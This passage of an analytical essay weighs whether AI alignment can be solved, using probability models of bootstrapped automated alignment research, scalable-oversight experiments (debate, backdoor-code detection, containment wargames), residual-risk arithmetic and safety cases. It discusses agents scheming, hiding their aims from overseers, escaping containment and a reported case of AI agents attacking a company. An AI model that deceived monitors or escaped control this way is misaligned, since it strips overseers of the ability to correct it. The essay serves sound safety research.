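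The original argument is speculative, since a superintelligence might delegate to exact copies of itself, and its author admits that even a superintelligence with limited powers would be bad enough. But the two ceilings are useful when stating a credence, because "alignment is impossible" could be a claim about either. Suppose the standard covers systems at level 80. If *C*<sub>H</sub> is 60 and *C*<sub>S</sub> is 100, people can't align those systems, but a solution exists. If *C*<sub>S</sub> is 70, even a superintelligence can't align them. Failed human effort is evidence about *C*<sub>H</sub> but very weak evidence about *C*<sub>S</sub>.

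When *C*<sub>H</sub> is 60 and *C*<sub>S</sub> is 100, people might still align a system at level 80 indirectly. They could align a system at level 60, which might be able to align one at level 70, and so on.

### Aligning only the next system

Jan Leike has argued for this indirect route for years. In 2023 he co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which had four years to work out how to align superintelligence and a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. He told Rob Wiblin, in an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the team wanted to align a system about as smart as the best human alignment researchers. He said that training on human feedback would not scale, because it works only while people can tell a good answer from a bad one.

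Leike described the next stage to Daniel Filan (2023) in *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an episode of the podcast AXRP. The automated researcher would first work out how to align "the next iteration of itself", which would bring more brainpower to the problem. The process would repeat until some later system could align a superintelligence. This approach, often called bootstrapping, only requires each alignment method to work on the next system up.

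Filan objected that an AI useful for alignment research would have to be creative, make plans and understand misalignment very well, which might already make it dangerous. Aligning it could then be most of the problem. Leike called this an empirical question about which skills appear first. Developers can measure how good a system is at deceiving people or escaping their control, and compare that with how much it helps with alignment research. He also suggested giving it small, well-defined tasks, so that it would not need long-term goals. If this made it less capable, that wouldn't matter much, because a system used in-house doesn't have to compete in the market.

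Filan doubted that small tasks would be enough, because much of the difficulty of alignment research is deciding what needs doing. Leike agreed that this was a tension and proposed combining many small tasks into a larger whole. Whether that works depends on how much of the judgement about what needs doing can be exercised within the small tasks.

In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), written after he had moved to Anthropic, Leike argues that people need only build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well, instead of aligning superintelligence directly. He thinks they can manage this because alignment research is their own field, so they will be able to understand the model's work. And if humans can work out how to align a superintelligence, a human-level automated researcher can too.

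That last step is reasonable but conditional. A human-level researcher running in thousands of copies could find in a year what people would have found in a century. This helps a lot if the main worry is running out of time, but it doesn't help if humans could never find the answer. Only the 2023 version of the argument, in which each generation is smarter than the one before, offers a way past a human limit, and it depends on every step in the chain working.

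In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger calls handing alignment research to AI a very good plan, but not a reason for people to neglect the hard problems. Automation is gradual, so people may still be doing much of the work when those problems arise. Aligning the automated researcher may itself require solving some of them. People who haven't studied the problems can't judge how well the AI is doing. In a race, there may also be too little time to leave everything until the end.

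Part of the chain already exists for problems that people can measure. In August 2026 Anthropic researchers reported that AI agents had developed training methods to reduce ten common alignment failures, including deception and flattery. The agents' best method beat ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times as large. Each failure had a score, so the agents could tell when they had made progress. Alignment research as a whole has no such score, and Leike writes that his team made little progress in 2025 on hard tasks where success is difficult to judge.

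### How one wrong assessment can break the chain

A chain of ten systems works only if all ten links hold. If each link has a 99% chance of holding and the chances are independent, the whole chain has a 90% chance. At 95% per link, the chain's chance falls to 60%, and at 90% it falls to 35%.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) describes a link in more detail. In its model, many copies of Agent N work with human researchers to estimate the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). If the estimate is good enough, developers deploy Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2. The researchers also have to judge whether people will be able to check Agent N+1's research well enough for the next round, so a link can fail even when the new agent is well behaved.

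If the researchers find no way to align Agent N+1, they know it and can stop. Bowkis and colleagues worry more about a safety assessment that looks convincing and is wrong. They argue that this could happen even if no AI tries to sabotage the research, because human judgement is systematically flawed on many questions in alignment research, such as how much researchers can learn about a strong model by testing a weak, safe one. Physicists made a similar mistake in the nineteenth century, when they widely believed in the aether, a substance that was supposed to carry light waves. Experiments and a new theory eventually corrected that mistake, but a wrong safety assessment could lead developers to deploy a misaligned system before anyone noticed the error.

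Independent checks would help. If five reviewers each miss a tenth of serious flaws, independently of one another, only one flaw in 100,000 gets past all five, compared with one in ten if they all miss the same flaws. Copies of one model share their training and weights, so their mistakes are likely to coincide. Bowkis and colleagues add that training on human approval removes only the mistakes people notice.

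Leike suggests making up for an AI's weak research judgement by letting models try many ideas, keeping the most interesting findings and having the models replicate those many times. A reader replied under his essay that judgement enters every part of the work, down to which results an AI decides to plot, so nobody can check it separately. The reader also pointed out that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes. Repeating an experiment guards against chance results, but not against a mistaken assumption that every copy of the model shares.

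Shared errors don't always make the chain more likely to break. Suppose each of ten links has a 90% chance of holding. If the links are independent, the chance that all ten hold is 35%. If they rest on the same assumption, so that either all hold or all fail, it is 90%. But a forecaster who then counts ten successful safety assessments has counted the same one ten times. Bowkis and colleagues show how a chain could fail without anyone noticing, but they don't estimate how often assessments would go wrong, so a forecaster has to get that probability from somewhere else.

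### What a run of passed steps is worth

The record of past systems is one source of evidence. A model can divide the rise in capability into equal steps, each with the same unknown hazard, θ, which is the chance that the alignment method fails at that step if it has held until then. A forecaster who has no idea what θ is might again use a uniform prior.

As with runs of failed attempts, the chance of passing *m* steps in a row then averages 1/(*m* + 1). Passing *s* steps and then *n* more means passing *s* + *n* in a row, so Bayes' rule gives:

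> P(the next *n* steps hold, after *s* have held) = [1/(*s* + *n* + 1)] / [1/(*s* + 1)] = (*s* + 1)/(*s* + *n* + 1)

After nine steps have held, the next one has a 10/11 chance of holding, or 91%. The next ten have a 10/20 chance of all holding, or 50%, and the next ninety have a 10% chance.

Dividing the steps more finely makes little difference. If the nine past steps become eighteen half-steps and the next ten become twenty, the chance is 19/39, or 49%. It depends mainly on how far the method has come compared with how far it still has to go, and that comparison depends on the scale used to measure capability. If the whole history of AI amounts to one step and superintelligence is still ten steps away, the chance falls to 2/12, or 17%. Two forecasters who agree about the record can therefore disagree widely about the chance if one measures capability by computing power and the other by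 what systems can do.

A uniform prior gives zero probability to a method that works at every level, just as it did to "never". An optimist might put 10% of the prior on θ = 0. After nine passed steps, the chance that the next ten hold is then 76%, compared with 50% under the uniform prior, and the chance of holding forever is 53%. These results are as shaky as the earlier jump from 10% to 53% for "never", for the same reason.

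The formula also assumes that people can tell whether a method has passed a step. If a method failed at the sixth step and nobody noticed, the true count of passed steps is five, however many successful launches followed.

### Steps that people can no longer check

Leike and Hubinger disagree about how hopeful to be, but both think the steps so far have been the easy ones. Hubinger says people can still understand what current models are doing by reviewing it directly, though they sometimes need AI help simply because the records are long. Leike expects many current approaches to fail in the same way once models do things people can't follow. Researchers would then be trying to improve a score on a test they couldn't read and didn't fully trust.

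While people can check a system's work, they can find a fault, change the training and check again. A system that passes under those conditions shows that the process of checking and repair works, but not that the training would have produced a well-behaved system without the checks. Beyond a certain capability level, people will no longer be able to make those checks.

Hubinger also gives a reason why the systems themselves might change. He says a model can play many characters, among them AIs from fiction and its own best guess at how a real superintelligence would behave. A weak model plays a superintelligence badly, so training favours the fictional characters, which are obvious when they misbehave, for example by resorting to blackmail. As models improve, training starts to favour the more realistic superintelligence, which could hide its aims much better if misaligned. If he is right,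 problems become harder to detect at the same time as people lose the ability to check for them.

Suppose that nine steps have held, that people will be able to check the next two, and that the eight after those are beyond human checking and have a separate hazard. The chance that the next two hold is 10/12, or 83%. None of the eight steps beyond human checking has been passed yet, so with a uniform prior the chance that they all hold is 1/9, or 11%. The chance that all ten hold is 83% × 11%, or about 9%, compared with 50% when all the steps shared one hazard.

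A uniform prior is as hard to defend here as it was for research attempts, and a forecaster might have reason to use a narrower range.

| Assumption about the hazard of the eight unchecked steps | Chance that the next ten steps all hold |
|---|---|
| The same as for the checked steps | 50% |
| Separate, anywhere from 0 to 100% | 9% |
| Separate, anywhere from 0 to 20% | 40% |
| Separate, anywhere from 0 to 10% | 57% |

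The last figure is higher than the first because this forecaster claims to know that no unchecked step has a hazard above 10%. Passing nine steps could not establish that even for the checked steps, let alone the unchecked ones.

More success of the present kind hardly raises the chance if there is a separate hazard that could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. If 99 steps had held instead of nine, the chance would rise only from 9% to 11%. A forecaster who treats all steps alike would raise it from 50% to 91%.

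Someone unsure whether the unchecked steps are different can combine the two models. With a 30% probability that all steps share one hazard and 70% that the unchecked ones have their own, the chance is 30% × 50% plus 70% × 9%, or about 21%. The nine passed steps don't change the 30%, because they were equally likely under both models. Optimists and pessimists can therefore see years of successful launches and still disagree as much as before.

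There are also reasons to expect a smaller difference. Leike thinks current models will develop into an automated researcher through a series of small improvements, so safeguards can develop along with them. This assumes that capability doesn't jump suddenly. Hubinger hopes researchers can learn to read a model's internal processes, and sees no basic reason for that to get harder as models improve, even though their behaviour will become harder to judge. If this works, people might still be able to check systems whose outputs they can't follow, and the eight unchecked steps could become four or none.

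### Measuring oversight across a capability gap

Researchers can study the unchecked steps today by using a weaker overseer instead of a stronger system. They have a small model supervise a larger one on tasks where they know the right answer, so they can see how often the supervision succeeds and how that changes as the capability gap between the models widens.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) did this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* with 14 language models and four games. In three of the games, an overseer tries to catch or contain an opponent. In the fourth, debate, it decides which of two debaters is right. Every model played both sides against the others, except that one was missing from debate and one from the wargames.

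Engels and colleagues turned the results into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If the overseer's rating in a game is *G* and its opponent's is *H*, then:

> P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*H* − *G*)/400</sup>)

If the ratings are equal, the overseer wins half its games. If it is 400 points behind, it wins one in eleven. Engels and colleagues measured general ability by each model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. They fitted lines showing how skill at each game rises with general ability. Their full curve is flat for models too weak to play, rises in a straight line, and goes flat again once models play as well as the game allows.

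The lines differ greatly between games. In debate and the wargames, overseers improve with general ability while their opponents stay about the same. In Mafia, a party game with one secret enemy among six players, both sides improve but overseers improve faster. In the game of finding hidden flaws in code, opponents improve faster. Engels and colleagues conclude that a good oversight task should favour the overseer from the start and reward its intelligence more than its opponent's.

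They used the fitted lines to estimate how likely a chain of oversight is to succeed. In such a chain, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next, and the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step. For each game, they looked for the number of steps that maximized this product.

| Game | The overseer's task | Who gains more from general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
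|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret enemy among the players | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Tell whether a program has a hidden flaw | Opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI contained in a simulated company | Overseer | 9.4% |

Success generally falls further as the gap grows. The 51.7% figure for debate, though much higher than the others, is hardly better than guessing, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

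Their formula also shows why smaller steps help only up to a point. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable opponent, both sides gain one game point for each point of general ability, and the target is 800 points more capable than the first overseer. In a single step, the overseer is 400 points behind and has a 9% chance of success. With two steps, each is an even match, so the chance that both succeed is 25%. With four steps, each has a 76% chance, and the overall chance is 33%. With eight, each has an 85% chance, but the overall chance drops to 27% because all eight must succeed. If the overseer has no advantage over an equally capable opponent, the best plan is a single step, with a 1% chance of success.

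Forecasters shouldn't use these figures directly as the chance that alignment will fail. The 14 models cover a range of only 274 points, so the estimates at 400 points extend the fitted lines well beyond the data. The models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones are far more capable. The opponents behaved badly because the researchers instructed them to, which may not resemble real misalignment. Engels and colleagues measured single steps and multiplied the results, and they warn that in practice one step's errors could affect the next. Losing a game of Mafia also isn't equivalent to a catastrophe, and a developer could combine several kinds of oversight.

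A forecaster also can't use the estimates to judge whether a ceiling would be sharp. Success falls smoothly with the gap partly because the Elo formula and the straight lines guarantee it. The firmest result is the difference between games, because it shows that an overseer's chances depend on the task as well as the gap.

### Oversight experiments in 2026

Later work supports that result. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a form of debate in which one copy of a strong model proposes an answer, another copy criticises it, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is right. The tasks were programming problems and abstract puzzles with known solutions. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairs of models and made no measurable difference in the other two.

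Debate worked when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge also checked the critic's claims. The overall gap in ability didn't explain the results. Debate helped on the puzzles when the strong model could solve 62.5% of them alone and the judge only 12.5%, but not on the programming problems when the figures were 65% and 52%. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a law. But their finding fits Carlsmith's warning that capability has many dimensions, and it suggests that a forecaster should estimate the ceiling from the overseer's ability to check claims rather than its general intelligence.

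People may benefit more from debate than weak models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of a strong model argued about little-known scientific developments. Human judges chose the right one of two statements 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. When a single AI argued for one answer, accuracy didn't improve. Among AI judges, one model's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% and another's fell from 85% to 79%. The gain for people is encouraging, but 57.6% on a question with two possible answers is far below the reliability that a ten-link chain would need.

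Carro and colleagues also tested whether more judges would help. Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% for groups of people who used weighted voting. Adding more AI judges didn't improve accuracy significantly, as one would expect if they tend to make the same mistakes. When judges from a single model discussed a question, those in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. In groups of different models, they gave up wrong answers more often, so mixing models may restore some of the independence that copies of one model lack.

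Developers don't appear to have relied on these techniques yet. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using such an oversight protocol in production. If that is right, none of the steps passed so far has tested the methods that will have to work once people can no longer check the results themselves.

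## Modelling alignment with a remaining probability of failure

A method can control a class of AI systems nearly all the time and still fail occasionally. A forecaster who expects this can treat the outcome as a residual risk, such as a 2% chance of losing control within 50 years, and ask how low it could go. Much depends on how the risk changes over time.

### Converting between actions, systems and years

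If each action has a probability *p* of causing the specified harm, and the outcomes are independent, the probability of at least one harm in *n* actions is:

> 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

When the result is small, it is close to *n* × *p*. Butler and Finelli use this formula in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* to calculate how rare errors must be for aircraft software to meet a safety requirement. If the software handles ten inputs a second and may fail on only one ten-hour flight in a billion, it can make an error on no more than about one input in 360 trillion.

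The same conversion works for AI agents. Suppose each action has a one in a quadrillion (10<sup>15</sup>) chance of starting a catastrophe, each copy of the agent takes 10,000 actions a day, and a million copies are running.

| Unit | Probability of a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| One action | One in a quadrillion |
| One copy, one year | One in 270 million |
| A million copies, one year | 0.36% |
| A million copies, ten years | 3.6% |
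| A million copies, a century | 31% |

All five rows describe the same agents, so a residual risk means little without its unit. The number of copies matters as much as the safety of each one. If developers make each copy ten times safer but run ten times as many, the yearly risk stays the same.

### When copies share a fault

The table assumes that copies fail independently, but copies of one model share their faults. Telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until 15 January 1990. That day, a flaw in software that AT&T had installed on all its long-distance switches caused them to disable one another, and much of the network failed for about nine hours.

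Shared faults can make a catastrophe less likely. Suppose that 999 models in 1,000 have no catastrophic fault and the other one fails on one action in a trillion. The average risk per action is still one in a quadrillion, but a million copies of the faulty model would almost certainly cause a catastrophe within two years. The chance of a catastrophe is therefore about 0.1% over either a year or a century. If failures were independent, it would rise from 0.36% over a year to 31% over a century.

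This 0.1% is an epistemic probability, which reflects what an assessor knows. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* calls a particular model's failure rate its aleatory probability. That rate is either one in a trillion or zero, and the assessor can't tell which.

Assuming independence is much more dangerous when the harm requires many copies to fail together, as when reviewers all miss the same flaw. If 1,000 AI monitors each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day, and a single shared fault causes all of that risk, all 1,000 fail together about once every hundred days. Roman Yampolskiy raised a similar concern on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) when he discussed the OpenAI agents that had attacked the company Hugging Face that summer. He thought each agent could easily treat the others as itself because they were all instances of one model.

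### The argument that any error rate is fatal

Yampolskiy thinks that even a tiny residual risk is fatal if it persists. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's 2024 *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, he compares controlling a superintelligence to building a perpetual motion machine. He says developers would have to create the most complex software ever, get it right on the first try, and keep it free of bugs for a hundred years or more. He made the same comparison on The Great Simplification, calling the goal a "perpetual safety machine" that never fails, however much it improves itself and whoever attacks it.

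*Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks the 2024 interview down into premises. AI systems will keep changing and will meet malicious people. Nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely, and mathematical verification can approach certainty but never reach it. After an existential failure, there is no second chance. If some risk therefore remains every year, forever, failure looks inevitable.

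Lex Fridman, the interviewer, objected that making a model do something unintended is a long way from making it kill billions of people. Yampolskiy replied that the damage grows with what a system can do, so today's failures are small only because today's systems are weak. That is a good reason not to be reassured by harmless bugs, but a capable system's errors won't all be as bad as its worst possible error. Nuclear power stations often have minor faults but very rarely have meltdowns. The premise that software will continue to have bugs is therefore not enough to support the conclusion, which requires a continuing risk of *catastrophic* bugs.

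The comparison with perpetual motion also doesn't show that alignment is unsolvable over a limited period. Physics rules out a machine that runs for ever without a supply of energy, but it allows a clock that runs for fifty years on a battery. Yampolskiy accepts the equivalent for AI, since he told Fridman that people can "definitely keep up for a while". His argument is about an unlimited period, so a forecaster who only requires alignment to last fifty years can accept it and still call alignment solvable.

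Tam Hunt, a lawyer and philosopher, and Yampolskiy defend counting risk over an unlimited period in *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023). They think the risk has to be counted for every decade of humanity's future, which could last billions of years, and they reject merely probabilistic confidence when so much is at stake. It is reasonable to care about the whole future, but refusing to accept any probability of failure sets a standard of zero risk, which almost nothing people build could meet.

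### How fast the hazard has to fall

Yampolskiy's conclusion follows if the hazard, measured here per year instead of per capability step, stays constant. At 0.1% a year, the chance of failure within 1,000 years is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63%, and it approaches 100% over longer periods.

If the hazard starts at 0.1% a year and halves every ten years, the total risk of failure stays near 2% however long the system runs, as in the earlier example of challenges whose risk keeps halving. The system could fail in any year, but it has about a 98% chance of never failing.

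Permanent safety remains possible if the yearly risks add up to a finite total over all future years and no single year makes failure certain. If the total is infinite, which can happen even when the risk falls every year, failure is certain eventually.

| What happens to a hazard that starts at 0.1% a year | Risk over 100 years | Risk over 1,000 years | Risk over unlimited time | Time until the risk reaches 50% |
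|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every ten years | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 100% | 61 years |
| Stays constant | 9.5% | 63% | 100% | 693 years |
| Falls with the square root of time (a tenth of its starting value in year 100) | 1.8% | 6.0% | 100% | About 120,000 years |
| Falls in proportion to time (a tenth of its starting value in year 10) | 0.5% | 0.7% | 100% | More than 10<sup>300</sup> years |
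| Halves every ten years | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | Never |

Failure is eventually certain in the first four rows, but they describe very different worlds. In the fourth, the Sun will die long before the risk reaches 5%. Over 1,000 years, that world is also safer than the one in the last row, where failure is not certain.

Yampolskiy's own survey, *On Controllability of AI*, contains a better test. It quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that an impossibility proof would have to rule out a "bounded low cumulative failure probability" over many rounds of self-modification. Even if each round carries some risk, the total could stay low, and the argument from software bugs doesn't rule that out.

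A long run without failure also doesn't show that the hazard is falling fast enough. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) consider a program with a constant but unknown failure rate and derive nearly the same formula as the one for a run of passed steps. Ten safe years therefore give a 50% chance of ten more, but only a 1% chance of 990 more. The *estimated* hazard falls in inverse proportion to time, as in the fourth row, because surviving makes the worst failure rates less likely. That is still too slow to make permanent safety possible. To believe in permanent safety, a forecaster needs a reason to think the hazard itself is falling, or a prior that allows for a hazard of zero.

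### Reasons to expect a fall, and reasons not to

The best reason to expect a fall is that engineers find faults and fix them. Littlewood and Strigini report data from a military-style command and control program that its developers tested and repaired through 130 failures. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew about twelvefold, from 6,380 units to 74,364, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054.

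So the failure rate fell, but only roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of testing time. If that continued forever, the program would be in the third row of the table and another failure would be certain. Littlewood and Strigini have consistently seen such diminishing returns. They explain them by the order in which faults are found: those that cause frequent trouble appear early, so engineers remove them first and are left with the rare ones. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. With a million copies running, a fault like that would cause an error about every two days.

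This evidence doesn't rule out a rate of zero, since a program has finitely many faults and engineers might eventually remove them all. But the developers of the command program could learn from 130 failures, which is impossible when the failures are existential catastrophes. AI developers have to learn from smaller failures that are similar enough to the catastrophic ones to reveal the same faults. The attack on Hugging Face may have been such a failure. Yampolskiy counts it as a positive sign that at least two AI companies paused some of their most advanced work for a couple of weeks afterwards, though he also asks what else AI systems have done that nobody has detected.

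Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can increase a program's failure rate by any amount, and that running the repaired program for a long time seems to be the only way to gain confidence in the fix. A new AI model changes far more than a typical software repair does. If developers replace their models every few months, no version may run long enough to justify much confidence.

The hazard might also rise and then fall. Transformer quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who thinks problems are particularly likely when AI systems become more powerful than humans, because they can then do many more things, including hiding what they do. If most of the danger comes from that transition, the yearly risk could be much smaller for people who get through it. Ryan Greenblatt told Transformer that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" later, once models are qualitatively very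 superhuman. On his view, the hazard could keep rising for as long as capability does, unless people develop better methods in time.

Yampolskiy gives two reasons to expect the probability of failure to rise. Defenders have to protect everything, while an attacker needs to find only one weakness, so the attacker's advantage grows with its capability. Testing also becomes dangerous, because a system might escape before anyone has decided whether to release it. He thinks current precautions, such as isolating a system from the hardware and limiting who can interact with it, reduce the risk and provide more time but don't make AI safe.

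Gaining time can still be very valuable. If such precautions cut the hazard from 1% a year to 0.1% for 20 years, the risk over that period falls from 18% to 2%. Whether the benefit lasts beyond then depends on what people do during those 20 years.

The forum post *Designing for perpetual control* takes up Yampolskiy's point about software that rewrites itself. A machine that keeps learning keeps changing, and perhaps only a tiny fraction of the possible changes are safe. One reader commented that humanity is also a perpetual learning machine, so the same logic would apply to human civilisation. Civilisation may well destroy itself one day, so the comparison doesn't refute the argument, but it does show that we can't infer the hazard from continual change alone. The reader also thought that people couldn't control much more intelligent entities for long, so the comparison offers hope only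 for an AI system's ability to keep itself stable.

Nobody has measured which of these forces is stronger, so a forecaster has to assign probabilities to several paths. For example, they might give 60% to a hazard that starts at 0.1% a year and halves every decade, and 40% to one that stays at 0.1%. The risk of failure is then about 5% over a century, 26% over 1,000 years and 41% over unlimited time. Nearly all of that 41% comes from the 40% assigned to a constant hazard. A forecaster who calls alignment "unsolvable" because failure is inevitable in the long run should therefore state the probability they give to a hazard that never falls fast enough.

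### What testing can show

A standard may also require developers to *demonstrate* that the risk is low, and the limits on doing so are much firmer. If a system fails on a fraction *p* of trials, the chance that it passes *n* independent trials is about *e*<sup>−*np*</sup>, which is 5% when *np* is about 3. After *n* trials without a failure, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. For example, 3,000 trials without a failure support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%.

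Demonstrating a failure rate of one in a billion per hour requires three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for a single system. Running copies in parallel shortens this. For a system that should fail on only one ten-hour flight in a billion, Butler and Finelli calculate that testers would wait, on average, more than a million years to see a single failure with one copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Cost rarely allows testing more than ten copies of such systems.

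AI developers have an advantage here, because software is easy to copy. A million copies would accumulate three billion hours in about four months. But that would establish the failure rate of a single copy, and the world is exposed to failures from every copy in use. To show that a whole fleet has less than a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, testers would need about 3,000 years of failure-free operation by the fleet, or the same total operating time from extra copies. If the catastrophe could come only from the fleet acting together, or from its effect on the rest of the world, each trial would have to include the whole fleet and a realistic world around it.

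Testers must also be able to recognise a failure. Butler and Finelli note that checking whether a program's answer is correct often takes much longer than producing it. Once people can no longer check an AI's work, they could count its failures as successes.

Finding and fixing faults doesn't help much at these levels. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analyse, developers removed bugs from a program, and its failure rate fell from 98% of inputs at the first recorded stage to 0.08% at the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the one-in-a-billion standard for a ten-hour flight after they had removed 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing.

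Reducing the number of risky decisions helps more. Butler and Finelli assume that each test takes a tenth of a second and that the system has to meet the same one-in-a-billion standard. If the system handles ten inputs a second in use, the expected testing time is 1.14 million years. At one input an hour it falls to 32 years, and at one a month to 16 days. This suggests that an AI system allowed to take only a few irreversible actions would be much easier to test than one that acts freely. The figures are optimistic, though, because systems that handle fewer inputs usually take longer over each one, and rare, important decisions are harder to simulate than routine ones.

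An engineer can test a bridge by loading it with more weight than it will ever carry. Littlewood and Strigini explain why this seldom works for software. A bridge that holds 100 tonnes will also hold 90, but a program can handle one input correctly and fail on one that differs by a single digit. Software often has no measure of "stress" that testers can increase to create a safety margin.

Strong enough prior knowledge could fill the gap. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a tester wants to conclude that a program has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only a thousand. To reach that conclusion, the tester essentially has to believe it before the test begins.

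Very reliable systems are still possible. People have built some, and years of use across many copies have confirmed their reliability, but it is hard to know beforehand that a system is so reliable. A forecaster could therefore give a 70% chance that developers will reach a one-in-a-million risk and almost no chance that they will demonstrate it by testing alone.

### Aviation's "extremely improbable"

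Aviation regulators require failures that would destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which usually means a probability of less than one in a billion per hour of flight. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, at this limit, a given critical function has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years. They consider the requirement reasonable because each aircraft depends on many critical systems.

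A limit of one failure in a billion hours would be less strict for AI than it sounds. A single system running all year at that rate has about a one in 114,000 chance of failing, nearly 900 times the annual limit of one in a hundred million that Stuart Russell wants for losing control of AI. Russell's figure is closer to a requirement of less than one failure in a trillion hours, which Littlewood and Strigini quote for a processor on urban trains.

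The aviation requirement also leaves out software faults, because nobody can demonstrate such a low failure rate for complex software. According to *Design for Validation*, Britain's Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320, which depends on its computers to fly, but a senior official there admitted that the agency could not fully verify the aircraft's software. Regulators instead rely largely on how carefully developers specify, write and check software.

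AI developers could copy this approach, but they have much less experience to draw on. Littlewood and Strigini apply the same arithmetic to development methods as to passed steps, so after nine successful products in a row, the tenth still has a 1 in 11 chance of failing, which is far from "extremely improbable".

### Safety cases and risk thresholds

A safety case combines tests with other evidence. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, define AI systems as acceptably safe if the estimated probability that they cause a catastrophe during a deployment window is below a threshold, for example 0.1%.

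This standard is graded, and it specifies most of what a claim about solvability leaves open. The developer has to define the systems, including the people and software around them, the outcomes to prevent, and how long the approval lasts. Clymer and colleagues also want lower probability thresholds for worse harms, as in aviation, so a probability that is tolerable for a hundred deaths would be far too high for the disempowerment of humanity.

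Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument that a developer could use to show that an AI system is safe. The developer could argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe even without restrictions, or that it is unable to get past the controls around it. If it could do both, the developer might argue that it behaves as intended anyway. For the most advanced systems, people might have to rely on other AI systems that they have reason to trust. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through these arguments in that order as AI becomes more capable. They rated 16 examples on how practical they are, how much confidence they could give and whether they would work for very powerful AI, and none got full marks on all three.

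A safety case can also give a low probability of failure because it leaves something out. Clymer and colleagues cite the inquiry into the loss of the Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft. The inquiry recommended "risk cases", which concentrate on how a system could fail. Clymer and colleagues suggest that independent experts write one for each AI safety case, so that an evaluator sees the arguments on both sides.

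The chance that a safety argument is wrong can easily exceed the risk it calculates. Suppose a safety case puts the risk at 0.01%, but there is a 2% chance that it rests on a serious mistake, in which case the risk is 10%. The total risk is then about 0.21%, more than twenty times the stated figure and above the 0.1% threshold. The developer would need better evidence that the argument is sound, since a more precise calculation wouldn't help.

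The *AI Safety Index* found that companies often state their own standards in words rather than numbers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes the policies of leading developers as meant to keep risks "at an acceptable level". In 2025 Anthropic judged the risk of its models contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage to be very low but not negligible. A reader could take "very low" to mean 1% a year or one in a million a year. Over a decade, the first is a risk of about 10% and the second is one in 100,000.

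Some standards quantify the harm but describe its probability only in words. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May 2026, explains how the company's practices fit new laws, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, and covers catastrophic risks as that act defines them. The act counts an incident as catastrophic if, among other conditions, it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, but it describes the risk only as "foreseeable and material". Amodei instead quantifies the probability, giving a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", but leaves the harm undefined.

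| Standard | Harm | Highest acceptable probability | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation requirement | A catastrophic failure, excluding software faults | One in a billion | An hour of flight |
| Russell | Loss of control of AI | One in a hundred million | A year |
| Clymer and colleagues | A catastrophe of specified severity | 0.1%, as an example | One deployment window |
| California's law | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | None given: "foreseeable and material" | None given |
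| Developers' policies, as METR describes them | Risks from the most advanced models | None given: "an acceptable level" | None given |

If regulators approve a system for a limited period and reassess it before each renewal, nobody has to show that it will stay safe for ever. But using the same risk threshold at every renewal permits a constant hazard. If each approval lasts a year and allows a 0.1% risk, a thousand consecutive approvals allow a total risk of 63%, even if every developer always meets the standard. To keep the total near 2%, regulators would have to halve the permitted risk every ten years, and they would soon be requiring levels of safety that no test could confirm.

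## Testing whether the outcome is close to all-or-nothing

Anyone who sets a target such as 1% residual risk assumes that developers can reduce the risk gradually. Some researchers instead expect the risk to stay near 100% until alignment methods are very good, and then to fall sharply. If they are right, a forecaster loses little by treating alignment as either solved or unsolved. They argue that developers get no second chance, that human values are fragile, and that methods could fail when AI capability jumps.

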